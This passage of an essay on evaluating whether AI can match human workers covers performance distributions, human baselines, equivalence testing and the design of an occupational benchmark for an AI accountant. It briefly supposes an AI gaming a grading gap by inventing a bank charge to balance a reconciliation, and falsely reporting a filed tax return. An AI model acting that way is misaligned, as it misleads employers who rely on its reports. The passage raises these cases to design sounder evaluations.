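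The study excluded people whose performance only a supervisor had rated, because employers often tell supervisors to spread their ratings along a bell curve. But the study's own sampling method could also affect the shape of the performance distribution, because it included only researchers with at least one article in a top journal and left out everyone who tried and failed to publish there.

Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014) replied in *On the Distribution of Job Performance* that such choices explain many of the extreme results. They set seven conditions for a suitable measure, including that it should cover the full range of performers, combine many behaviours and compare people in similar jobs. In data from workplaces, laboratories, sport and simulations, measures that came closer to meeting the conditions fitted a bell curve better, and those that failed one or more could look highly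 skewed.

One of the original researchers also moved away from the power law in later work. Joo, Aguinis and Bradley (2017), in *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*, compared seven distribution shapes in 229 samples, which included bank tellers, call centre staff and grocery checkers. A distribution with an exponential tail best described 75 percent of the samples. Such a distribution has more high performers than a bell curve, but fewer extreme ones than a power law.

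This dispute is partly another instance of the criterion problem. Beck and colleagues want performance measures to reflect behaviour, while Joo and colleagues define performance by accumulated results. An insurance agent whose daily behaviour at work is only slightly more effective than a colleague's may sell far more over a career, because satisfied clients recommend the agent to friends. Both descriptions could therefore be accurate for the same office.

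When performance in a job is skewed, the average worker and the typical worker are different standards for a job-equivalence definition. Suppose ten agents sell 20, 25, 30, 35, 40, 45, 50, 55, 100 and 600 policies a year. The average is 100, but the median is 42.5. An AI that sells 80 outperforms eight of the ten agents but is still 20 percent below the average. It also sells far fewer than the agent who makes 60 percent of the sales, which matters if "most economically valuable work" refers to the value of what people produce.

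### The people in current comparisons

GDPval sets a high standard for its human experts. Patwardhan and colleagues required at least four years' experience and a record of promotion and management responsibility, and candidates had to pass an interview and a quiz. The experts had 14 years' experience on average, and their past employers included Boeing, Goldman Sachs and BBC News. An AI that loses most comparisons with such people could still be better than the recruits an insurer hires every month. But experience doesn't determine a worker's percentile in job performance, since some people do a job for decades without becoming very good at it.

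The Remote Labor Index compares AI with experienced freelancers. Mazeika and colleagues recruited 358 people who had completed an average of 89 jobs on Upwork. Freelancers choosing past work to sell will probably pick good samples, so the AI is compared with their better work. The professional who made each deliverable also supplied the brief, and may have learned things from the client that the brief leaves out.

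Human deliverables also have a success rate of 100 percent by definition, because the index includes only projects that a professional completed successfully. We should therefore compare the best AI's automation rate of 41.3 percent with how often a second freelancer, working from the same brief, would match the first. That rate is probably well below 100 percent, given that software maintainers in METR's study would have accepted only 68 percent of human fixes that their projects had already merged.

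Other researchers want to compare AI with people in general. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose a Google DeepMind framework that tests ten cognitive abilities, such as memory and reasoning. It would compare the AI with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education and work with the same instructions and tools. Evaluators would then report the percentage of people the AI outperforms at each ability. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, try to estimate how the whole world's population would do on each test question.

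These populations make sense as comparisons for general abilities but not for jobs. Most adults have never written an insurance proposal, so an AI could write one better than 95 percent of adults and worse than every licensed agent. A question that one person in 1,000 can answer is rated very hard on a scale based on the world's population, but it may be routine for an actuary, who calculates insurance risks.

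### Workers who use AI themselves

Many professionals now use AI, so evaluators also have to decide whether the human in the comparison can use it too. Suppose an insurance agent working alone prepares 100 acceptable proposals a month, an AI alone prepares 120, and an agent using the AI prepares 130. The AI outperforms the unaided agent, but an insurer that replaced an AI-assisted agent with the AI alone would get 120 proposals a month instead of 130.

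The right comparison depends on the purpose. An employer considering replacing its staff should compare the AI with what they can do now, including with AI tools. Someone who wants to know whether machines have caught up with human ability should compare it with people working without AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's milestone uses human performance in 2025 as the standard, so the standard doesn't rise as AI tools improve. But some professionals already used AI in 2025, so the standard includes some AI-assisted work.

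A human baseline can also allow AI use without representing people who use AI well. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) collected answers from 420 crowd workers, who answered an average of 18 questions each and spent about three minutes on each question. They could use the internet and AI tools but were told not to rely exclusively on AI. If people in such a baseline copy answers from the model under test, the evaluator is partly comparing the model with itself. Suppose people get 60 percent of questions right by themselves and the AI gets 80 percent. If people copy the AI's answers to a random half of the questions, their score rises to 70 percent and the gap halves, even though their ability and the AI's are unchanged.

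### How good the human baselines are

Romero and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues that found widespread flaws in the human baselines used to evaluate AI. Many samples were small or made up of people who were easy to recruit. People and models sometimes answered different questions, and researchers often failed to report the uncertainty in the human scores.

Recruiting more people doesn't guarantee a good baseline, because they may not try hard. In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025), 517 crowd workers solved puzzles set in small simulated worlds, with 20 attempts at each problem. Their scores varied widely, often because some tried harder than others. To represent an average person who was paying attention, the researchers used the 80th-percentile score on each problem as the "human" score.

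This corrects for laziness, but it can also produce a score higher than any real person would be expected to get. Suppose everyone tries hard and has an independent 30 percent chance of solving each problem. The 80th-percentile attempt at a problem is a success if at least five of the 20 attempts succeed. That would happen on about 76 percent of problems, so the "human" score would be about 76 percent, even though each person would be expected to solve only 30 percent.

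Removing poor effort also makes the baseline a measure of people's maximum performance, whereas an AI would replace their typical performance, inattentive afternoons included.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, would make such choices easier to see. Evaluators who follow it report how many people were in the human baseline, their qualifications, how they were recruited and the conditions in which they worked. They also have to explain their choice if they summarise the human scores differently from the AI's and don't use the average. These details let readers notice when "human performance" means crowd workers spending three minutes on each question, although reporting them doesn't improve a weak baseline.

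### Why finding no difference does not show equality

Suppose an evaluator has chosen suitable human agents, and an AI scores 48 percent against them on 220 tasks, with ties counted as half a win. If ties are rare and each task gets one verdict, the standard error is:

0.5 ÷ √220 = 0.034, or 3.4 percentage points

The 95 percent confidence interval for the AI's win rate extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from 41.4 to 54.6 percent. It includes 50 percent, so the difference between the AI and the agents is not statistically significant. The results are also compatible with an AI that wins only 42 percent of the time, so they do not establish that the AI performs as well as people, though a developer might announce that it does.

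This mistake is easiest to make with the least precise tests. With 20 tasks, the interval would run from 26 to 70 percent, and an AI would have to do very badly before anyone could detect a difference. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, call the mistake one of the most widespread misinterpretations in science. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and nearly all of those articles had only failed to find a significant difference.

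A test can show that any difference between two scores is too small to matter, but not that the scores are exactly equal. The evaluator first chooses a margin, which is the largest acceptable difference.

- An equivalence test asks whether the AI is neither worse nor better than people by more than the margin. It succeeds if the whole confidence interval lies within the margin on both sides of 50 percent.
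- A non-inferiority test asks only whether the AI is worse by more than the margin. It succeeds if the bottom of the interval is above 50 percent minus the margin.

Most job-equivalence definitions require an AI to work "at least as well" as people, so they call for a non-inferiority test. An equivalence test would be unsuitable because an AI that was far better than people would fail it. A definition that requires AI to outperform people needs stronger evidence than either test requires, with the whole interval above 50 percent.

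With a margin of 5 points, the AI in the example fails both tests, because 41.4 is below 45. With a margin of 10 points it passes both, because the whole interval lies between 40 and 60. The evaluator therefore has to choose the margin before seeing the results, because otherwise they could pick whichever margin gives the verdict they want.

Repeated grading can make the evidence look stronger than it is. If the evaluator treated GDPval's 1,980 comparisons, nine per task, as independent tasks, the interval would shrink to 45.8–50.2 percent and the AI would appear to pass with the 5-point margin. But nine verdicts on one insurance proposal are weak evidence of how the AI would do on other proposals. Averaging the nine verdicts does make each task's score less noisy. If that lowered the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.35, the interval would start at 43.4 percent, and the AI would still fail.

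Grading more tasks would narrow the interval. If experts graded all 1,320 tasks in the full GDPval set once each and the AI again scored 48 percent, the interval would start at 45.3 percent, just enough to pass. Some AI researchers already account for the number of questions. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested models on law school admission questions. It used an equivalence margin of 2 points for a set of 1,037 questions but made no equivalence claim from an official test of 77 because that test was too short.

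Another study, *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026), compared AI systems on 635 items with a preset margin of 5 points. One system was equivalent to GPT-5.2 within that margin. The comparison with Claude Opus 4.6 would have passed only with a margin of 7 points, so the study kept to its original margin and reported "near-parity" instead of a match. The same method would work for comparing AI systems with people.

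### How wide the margin should be

Lakens suggests that psychologists without a practical or theoretical reason for a particular margin should use the smallest effect they have the resources to detect. This is a reasonable starting point in basic research, but it would be a bad rule for AGI claims, because a developer who paid for only 20 tasks would get a very wide margin, and a weak AI could pass.

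The margin should instead reflect how much loss an employer or its customers could accept. An insurer might tolerate proposals slightly less clear than its agents' but accept almost no increase in unpaid claims. Tomek and colleagues argue that a subjective margin isn't a flaw as long as researchers state and justify it, because others can then object to it.

An evaluator who compares average scores for separate samples of human and AI work needs larger samples if the margin is stricter. According to Lakens, an equivalence test needs about 70 observations in each group for a margin of half a standard deviation, and 1,713 for a margin of a tenth of a standard deviation. In a job where the standard deviation of output is 32 percent of the average, those margins are 16 and 3.2 percent of average output.

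Drug regulators have long experience with such tests, because companies often want to show that a new medicine is no worse than an existing one. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) warns that a trial that can't detect real differences makes treatments look more alike than they are. This makes it harder to show that a new drug is superior, but it also makes a worse drug more likely to pass a test of non-inferiority.

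Random grading errors cause the same problem in AI evaluations because they pull win rates towards 50 percent. With the earlier error rate of 18 percent, an AI that would win 38 percent of its comparisons under correct grading will score about 42 percent. On a large enough benchmark, it could therefore pass a test that allows a margin of 10 points below 50 percent.

Where ethics allow, the agency considers it scientifically ideal to give some patients the new drug, some the existing drug and some a placebo. If the existing drug doesn't beat the placebo as expected, the trial probably can't detect differences between treatments. Someone evaluating an AI could similarly include proposals by trainees. If experts can't distinguish the trainees' proposals from those of experienced agents, their failure to distinguish the AI's proposals is very weak evidence that the AI matches those agents.

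### Why winning half the time is not parity with the occupation

An AI's win rate of 50 percent means only that graders prefer its work as often as they prefer the particular human deliverables in the test. In GDPval, each task has one deliverable from one expert, and those experts are not a random sample of their occupations.

An AI's win rate against human deliverables doesn't show how it ranks among agents unless we also know how good those deliverables are. If they are as good as the usual work of someone one standard deviation above the average agent, an AI that wins half of its comparisons is about as good as that person, and better than about 84 percent of agents. If they are half a standard deviation below average, perhaps because busy experts rushed them, the same win rate makes the AI better than only about 31 percent of agents.

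A win rate also does not measure how much better or worse each piece of work is. An AI could write slightly clearer proposals on 110 tasks, leave out essential cover on the other 110, and still score 50 percent.

The average can also hide differences between occupations. An AI that won every comparison in 22 of GDPval's 44 occupations and lost every one in the rest would have an overall win rate of 50 percent without being equal to the human workers in any occupation. Real results would be less extreme and harder to interpret. With five public tasks for each occupation, the standard error for one occupation is about 22 points, so a win rate of 60 percent among insurance agents would be compatible with a true rate well above or well below 50 percent.

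### Errors near the threshold

Measurement error matters most when an AI is close to the standard. The table shows how often a 220-task test would measure an AI's win rate as below 50 percent when its true win rate is above 50 percent, assuming the same standard error of 3.4 points.

| True win rate | Chance of a score below 50% |
|---|---|
| 51% | 38% |
| 53% | 19% |
| 55% | 7% |
| 60% | Less than 1% |

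Errors in the other direction are equally common, and frequent testing gives them more chances to occur. Suppose a developer releases three models with true win rates of 44, 46 and 48 percent, and tests each on a new set of 220 tasks. The chance that at least one scores above 50 percent is about 39 percent. If the first score above 50 percent counts as the arrival of AGI, the developer runs a substantial risk of announcing it before any model has reached the standard.

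The human threshold is uncertain too. If an evaluator measures the output of 50 randomly chosen workers and uses the worker at the 90th percentile of the sample as the threshold, that worker's true rank in the occupation could easily be from about the 81st to the 97th percentile. In a job of medium complexity, the AI would have to produce between 1.28 and 1.60 times the average worker's output, depending on which 50 people the evaluator chose. This calculation assumes perfect measurement of each worker's output, so the real uncertainty is larger.

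A single arrival date doesn't show any of this uncertainty. If an AI's win rate rises by one point a month, an uncertainty of 6.6 points each way makes the date uncertain by more than six months each way, even without disagreement about which humans to compare it with. A range would be more accurate, such as "wins between 41 and 55 percent of comparisons with agents who have at least four years' experience". Burnell and colleagues similarly want evaluators to quantify the uncertainty around each estimate of where an AI ranks among people.

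When someone needs a yes-or-no answer, they can require the AI to clear the threshold by a margin. For the whole 95 percent interval to be above 50 percent on 220 tasks, the AI has to score about 57 percent. This makes false announcements rare but delays true ones, because an AI with a true win rate of 55 percent would pass only about a third of the time.

Which mistake is worse depends on what the verdict is for. An insurer that plans to dismiss its agents should want the AI to be clearly above the threshold. A government that requires extra safety precautions once AI matches human experts might want the precautions to apply unless the AI is clearly below the threshold. For an AI whose interval runs from 41.4 to 54.6 percent, the insurer should keep its agents and the government should require the precautions.

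## How to design evaluations based on occupational tasks

Evaluators can avoid many of these faults if they decide exactly what they want to claim before they collect any tasks. Suppose a furniture maker with 20 employees has one accountant, and a software company says its AI can do that job. An independent evaluator agrees to test this claim.

### Stating the claim and analysing the job

The claim "This AI can replace your accountant" doesn't specify most of what Aguilera Briones calls hidden parameters, so the evaluator writes a more specific one. For example, the claim could be that over a year, at a cost of up to $1,500 a month, the AI does the work of the only accountant in a manufacturing firm with 10 to 50 employees. The claim would also state that the AI does this work at least as well as the median accountant in such firms, and that the owner spends no more than two hours a week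 supervising it. The evaluator also lists failures that would disqualify the AI however good the rest of its work is, such as telling the owner that it has filed a tax return when it hasn't. Publishing the claim and the list before the test makes it harder for anyone to change "accountant" to "bookkeeping assistant" after a bad result.

According to the National Research Council, when the American armed forces built their job performance tests, they defined all the tasks in a job and cut the list to a manageable sample before designing the measures. To evaluate an AI on an accountant's job, the evaluator can start from the tasks in O*NET. But O*NET doesn't record how long tasks take, and it combines accountants in small firms with those in large corporations, so the evaluator could ask accountants at 15 small manufacturers to keep a diary of their hours for two months.

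Diaries can miss rare but important events. The psychologist John Flanagan developed the critical incident technique to find them. People who know the job describe specific occasions when someone did it very well or very badly, including what led up to the event, what the person did and what happened next. For example, a business owner might remember an accountant who received an email changing a supplier's bank details, phoned the supplier on the old number, and stopped an $18,000 payment to a fraudster. Such stories show which duties matter but not how common they are, because people rarely remember routine work such as entering invoices correctly.

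### Sampling the duties

With the firms' permission, the evaluator copies a year of their books, removes the names, and randomly samples tasks from each duty. The sampling is random because accountants who chose the tasks themselves might leave out the messy ones.

To test contextual performance, the evaluator hides problems in tasks that have another purpose. While preparing a monthly report, the AI comes across an invoice the firm has paid twice. In another task, the owner asks it to date a December sale in January to reduce this year's tax. The evaluator also has to specify what the AI may do without approval. For instance, it may ask the supplier for a refund, but it must ask the owner before deducting the amount from the next payment.

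Detecting rare failures requires many test cases. An AI that pays one fraudulent request in 20 would pass a test of 20 such requests without a mistake 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰). The AI would have to handle 59 different requests without a mistake before the evaluator could be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below one in 20. The evaluator can send each request to a fresh copy of the AI, whereas a human accountant who received all 59 would soon realise it was a test.

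### Recording what the work requires and what the grading checks

Hua and colleagues propose describing each task in a one-page record with four fields. Here is one for matching the firm's ledger to its bank statement (a reconciliation).

| Field | What the evaluator writes down | Entry for the reconciliation |
|---|---|---|
| Represented activity | The kind of work | Record-keeping and inspection |
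| Tested setting | The materials, tools, role and starting point | October's ledger and bank statement, the firm's accounting software, and a short email from the owner |
| Required work product | What the next person needs | A corrected ledger, a reason for each correction, and a list of differences still unexplained |
| Evaluated result | What the grading checks | Whether the ledger and the statement show the same balance |

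The last two entries don't match, so an AI could pass by inventing a $312 bank charge that makes the balances equal. Hua and colleagues call this an evaluation gap, meaning that the task requires something the grading doesn't check. They found one in a GDPval task to build a tool for assessing the risks of applicants for federal grants. The instructions required the tool to work for every type of applicant, but the public scoring guide didn't include a check for this.

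They distinguish such gaps from a scope boundary, where the missing part belongs to the wider job but neither the task nor the benchmark's claim includes it. Signing off and archiving the grant assessments is an example. GDPval's score is still a valid measure of the tool's quality, although it can't show that an AI could manage the whole grant process.

Whether an omitted task is a scope boundary or a gap depends on what someone uses the score to claim. If a company cites GDPval as evidence that its AI can replace grant managers, the evidence has to cover signing off, so leaving it out is a gap. Anyone who uses a benchmark to support a job-equivalence definition should therefore compare the last two fields again with that definition in mind.

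Filling in the record takes some judgement. When a second researcher independently described three benchmark tasks, the two descriptions agreed fully on 7 of the 12 fields and partly on the other 5. After the team clarified its definitions, a third researcher agreed fully on 10. The record also doesn't measure how serious a gap is, so an invented bank charge and an untidy heading would each take up one line.

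### Fixing the conditions and choosing the comparators

The AI and the human accountants should receive the same books, software and short emails, and an actor can play the owner and answer questions from a script. The test should cover several consecutive months of accounts, because an error in October's closing balance carries over into November. The AI should run at the effort setting that the $1,500 a month pays for.

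The evaluator randomly selects accountants from small manufacturers as the comparison group and lets them use their usual AI tools. If 30 accountants each work for two weeks, the evaluator must pay for more than a year of accounting, and so is strongly tempted to recruit fewer people or use whoever is available.

Before anyone sees the results, the evaluator also sets the largest acceptable shortfall for each duty, as a non-inferiority test requires.

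### Deciding between more tasks and more graders

A generalizability study shows which parts of a test make its scores inconsistent. In *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*, Shavelson, Gao and Baxter treat a score as a sample from all the combinations of tasks, occasions, raters and methods that a tester could have used. A generalizability study estimates several sources of error together, while ordinary reliability figures usually cover one at a time. The evaluator can then calculate which sources to spend money on reducing.

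In a common design, every grader marks every candidate's work on every task. Brennan, in *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory*, gives a formula for this two-facet design, where the facets are tasks and graders:

reliability = *C* ÷ (*C* + *CT* ÷ *t* + *CG* ÷ *g* + *R* ÷ (*t* × *g*))

- *C* is the variance between candidates' average performance over all possible tasks and graders.
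- *CT* is the variance that arises because candidates are better at some tasks than others, compared with their rivals.
- *CG* is the variance that arises because graders favour different candidates.
- *R* is all the remaining variance.
- *t* and *g* are the numbers of tasks and graders.

The National Research Council reports a US Navy study in which two retired machinist's mates watched 26 serving ones do 11 tasks in a ship's engine room. The examiners' total scores correlated 0.99, so differences between examiners contributed little to the error. But a sailor who did well on one task often did badly on another. Scores from a single task had a reliability of only 0.19. Using all 11 tasks raised it to 0.72, and 18 would have raised it to about 0.80. A study of 150 Marine infantrymen at two bases gave very similar results. Some observers suspected that the examiners had influenced each other,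 but the Council thought this was not widespread.

The examiners agreed so well partly because each task consisted of small steps in a fixed order, and they only had to mark whether the sailor had done each one. This method suits an accountant's reconciliation but not advice on whether the firm can afford a new van.

In a hypothetical example, an evaluator has $30,000. Preparing a task costs $1,000, and paying one grader to mark every candidate's work on it costs $500. For both reconciliations and advice, *C* is 10, *CT* is 40 and *R* is 20. Graders favour the same candidates when they mark reconciliations (*CG* = 0) but not when they mark advice (*CG* = 8).

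| What $30,000 buys | Reliability for reconciliations | Reliability for advice |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tasks, 1 grader | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| 15 tasks, 2 graders | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| 12 tasks, 3 graders | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| 10 tasks, 4 graders | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| 6 tasks, 8 graders | 0.59 | 0.55 |

For reconciliations, the money is better spent on tasks than on graders, but for advice the evaluator should halve the number of tasks to pay for three more graders. With one grader, the reliability for advice could never exceed 10 ÷ (10 + 8), or 0.56, because adding tasks doesn't reduce *CG*.

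AI graders have the same limit. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) analysed 350,000 judgements in which nine AI judges scored answers from dozens of AI systems. On MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, a single judge could not exceed a reliability of 0.60 however many questions it marked. Keeping only the six most recent judges raised the limit to 0.80. When judges instead chose the better of two answers, the limit rose to 0.99. This supports GDPval's use of paired comparisons, although GDPval's graders are human experts, not AI judges. Paired comparison added a different bias, since a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Evaluators can cancel this bias by showing each pair in both orders.

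Whether tasks or graders contribute more error depends on the evaluation. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that the choice of AI judge accounted for 44 percent of the variance in a safety benchmark's average score. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that needs no judge, the questions accounted for about 80 percent. Messing recommends running a small pilot to estimate how much error each source contributes before allocating the budget. On MMLU, this roughly halved the error for the same number of model calls, mainly by using fewer repeated runs and more questions and wordings.

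Scores can also depend on the occasion of testing. *Generalizability Theory and Military Performance Measurements* (Shavelson, 1991) illustrates this with invented times for five soldiers handling a revolver. The times had a reliability of 0.99 across tasks, but the soldiers' ranking changed between occasions and between the judges who timed them. With the variances given in the paper, the reliability for one judge on one occasion is only 0.41. For an accountant, a quiet week and the last week of the tax year could be two such occasions.

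For an AI, the evaluator should also vary the run by repeating the same task from the start. In Anand's study, the service that passed requests to the models had stored earlier replies, and at first it returned copies of them for 99.8 percent of the repeats. Anyone who missed this would have concluded that the judges were perfectly consistent.

The formula applies when the evaluator compares candidates with each other on the same tasks. If the AI has to reach a fixed pass mark instead, the difficulty of the chosen tasks and the strictness of the graders also count as error. In the Navy study, this lowered the reliability from 0.72 to 0.65. Testing human accountants on the same tasks therefore removes these two sources of error from the comparison.

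### Making ratings more specific

Some of the accountant's work has no answer key, so someone has to rate it. On a simple scale, the rater scores a quality such as communication from "poor" to "excellent". The textbook chapter *Performance Appraisal Part 1* points out that good communication may mean different things for a salesperson and a software developer.

Patricia Smith and Lorne Kendall proposed a remedy in 1963, the behaviourally anchored rating scale. Its designers collect critical incidents, have a second group of experts sort them by the quality they illustrate, and discard those that the experts sort differently. The experts then rate how good or bad each remaining incident is, and the designers place it on the scale as an example. For the accountant's care with payments, the scale might look like this:

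| Rating | Example |
|---|---|
| 5 | Phones the supplier on a known number before paying into a new account |
| 3 | Asks the owner whether the new account details are right |
| 1 | Pays into the new account without checking |

These scales take a lot of work to build, and they helped less than psychologists had hoped. In the most favourable of three studies, 57 trained managers at an aircraft plant rated 376 subordinates on both kinds of scale. The anchored scale produced less leniency and halo and closer agreement between raters. But in two samples of technicians (219 people in total), anchored scales were no better than overall ratings on any of five properties, including halo and consistency over time. In a study of 96 police officers, simple scales did at least as well as anchored ones. A related format, in which raters record specific behaviours, satisfied the officers most and gave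 them the clearest goals for improvement, which is useful to an employer but doesn't make the scores more accurate.

One reason may be that a better form doesn't help a manager who saw little of the work. The Navy's examiners had a specific score sheet, but they also watched every step as it happened. Evaluators can give graders the AI's full log, so anchors may help more in AI evaluations than they did in annual appraisals. The personnel research doesn't establish this, however.

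For AI graders, at least, the instructions make a large difference. To reach a reliability of 0.80 on the same questions, Anand needed 18 judges with a general five-point scale but only 3 with MT-Bench's own instructions, ten-point scale and model answers. All three features changed together, so the result doesn't show which of them helped.

### Using several measures and reporting a profile

Each duty needs a measure that suits it. The evaluator can check reconciliations against a complete key, ask accountants to compare monthly reports without knowing who wrote them, and use anchored ratings of the log to score the planted problems. When people do the rating, Caban recommends choosing an agreement statistic that fits the rating design. Cohen's kappa, for example, suits two fixed raters who sort every item into unordered categories, but not a changing panel that uses a five-point scale.

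Evaluators should report the results for each duty before adding them up. These invented results are on a 100-point scale, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Duty | AI's lead over the median accountant | Largest acceptable shortfall | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and reconciliation | 6 (3 to 9) | 2 | At least as good |
| Payroll and tax returns | 1 (−3 to 5) | 1 | Undecided |
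| Monthly reports and advice | −4 (−9 to 1) | 5 | Undecided |
| Handling the planted problems | −12 (−18 to −6) | 5 | Not good enough |

If these duties take 50, 25, 20 and 5 percent of an accountant's time, the AI leads by about 2 points overall. A vendor could truthfully advertise that lead, but the profile shows why the owner shouldn't rely on it. The profile also shows that the AI could take over the reconciliations now.

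### Trying the AI in the job

The owner might prefer a simpler test, such as giving the AI the job for six weeks. The tasks in this workplace trial come from customers, suppliers and the tax authority, which removes much of the problem of sampling tasks. Customers ask vague questions, last month's mistakes come back, and the AI has to work out what needs doing. The trial also measures usual performance and lets contextual performance affect the result.

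Ng's Turing-AGI test is a shorter, more controlled version of this idea, in which a judge designs several days of remote work. He argues that a fixed test set measures only a narrow part of intelligence, whereas a judge who can set any work can probe how general the AI is. But each judge tests only the work they choose. An AI that could do 80 percent of remote jobs would pass all five tests in five randomly chosen jobs 33 percent of the time (0.8⁵). The test would need many judges and many jobs to support a claim about AGI. Ng would also welcome a competition that every AI failed, because it would reduce hype. A clear failure is also easier to interpret than a pass.

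An ordinary workplace trial reintroduces other faults. The owner usually knows that the accountant is an AI, which can bias the rating. The main measure is again one supervisor's opinion. Each firm also supplies different work, and Brennan reports that raters tend to agree less when people do different tasks. A six-week trial is too short to cover a whole tax year, let alone an audit two years later.

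A trial also produces few cases. Suppose 20 firms try the AI, 20 others try a new human accountant, and the owners' average ratings come out equal. The 95 percent interval for the difference would extend about 0.6 standard deviations each way, so the AI could be much worse. If 20 firms each tried both in random order, and each owner's two ratings correlated 0.5, the interval would shrink to about 0.4 each way, but whichever came second would have to work from the books the first had kept.

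The evaluator can hide which accountant is the AI if the owners agree in advance not to be told and communicate only by email. The evaluator can then check whether this worked by asking the owners to guess at the end. Hiding the AI's identity might still be impossible if the law requires a person to sign the accounts.

Hua and colleagues consider workplace studies good evidence about the workers and workflows they cover, but want separate evidence before anyone applies the results to other organisations. It is probably best to run the occupational benchmark first, since it is safe to repeat and covers emergencies that may not occur during a six-week trial. A trial of the AIs that pass can then reveal duties the benchmark left out. For example, if the owners' main complaint is that the AI keeps emailing them about trivial differences, the evaluator can add a test for this to the next version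 of the benchmark.

### Whether definitions without jobs escape the problem

Another response is to define AGI without mentioning jobs. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper divides cognition into ten equally weighted abilities, including mathematics, reasoning, visual processing and long-term memory storage. The list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of studies of how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent. Both got zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information.

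*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes a scale with levels instead of a single threshold. An "Emerging" AGI is at least equal to an unskilled person over a wide range of non-physical tasks. "Competent", "Expert" and "Virtuoso" AGI reach the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults on most of those tasks, and a superhuman system outperforms everyone. The 2024 revision rates 2023 systems such as ChatGPT as only Emerging. The levels depend on what an AI can do, whether or not anyone has deployed it, so layoffs and regulations don't affect them.

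Both proposals avoid some difficult questions, such as how much disputed claims matter to an insurer or what an accountant's job includes. Many cognitive tests also have right answers. Morris and colleagues add that economic value may not cover some parts of intelligence, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence.

Hendrycks and colleagues have to show that their tests measure the same abilities in an AI as in people. For example, they count quick arithmetic as part of their "speed" ability. People who are quick at arithmetic tend to do better on other mental tests, but a pocket calculator is even faster and can only do arithmetic. Morris and colleagues warn that many psychological tests may not be valid for computers, and want evaluators to check this before using them.

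The equal weights are also open to dispute. An AI with full marks on nine abilities and no long-term memory would score 90 percent, which sounds close to AGI. The weights don't affect whether an AI counts as AGI, since Hendrycks and colleagues require a score of 100 percent, but they do affect how far away AGI seems to be.

Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks an AI must master to reach each level, how many, and whether some are compulsory. They also want tasks that people value in real life, many of which are work. To find out whether an AI writes as well as the 90th percentile of fluent adults, someone has to rank people's writing, and the raters will disagree as they do about monthly reports. The scale doesn't define AGI by jobs, but it still compares AI with people, and much of the difficulty of judging quality remains.

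The better approach depends on the purpose of the evaluation. A job-based measure, combined with evidence about prices and law, is more useful for forecasting how many accountants small firms will employ in 2030. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score measures "human-level AI, not economy-level AI" and does not directly predict automation. An AI accountant with no long-term memory might manage well by keeping notes on every supplier, and the firm's owner wouldn't care that it relied on notes instead of memory.

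Those notes matter for a claim about general intelligence because they may hide an inability to learn that would show up in unfamiliar work. Hendrycks and colleagues test narrow abilities partly to prevent an AI from compensating in this way. Developers could also make an AI good at today's jobs by training it on each one. A defender of job-based measures could reply that developers can train for cognitive tests too, and that real work is harder to fake because it requires many abilities at once. This is a good reason to include realistic work in a test of intelligence, but success in a familiar job doesn't show that an AI could learn a new one. To test this, the evaluator would have to give the furniture maker's AI accountant a job its developers had not prepared it for and see how quickly it improved.
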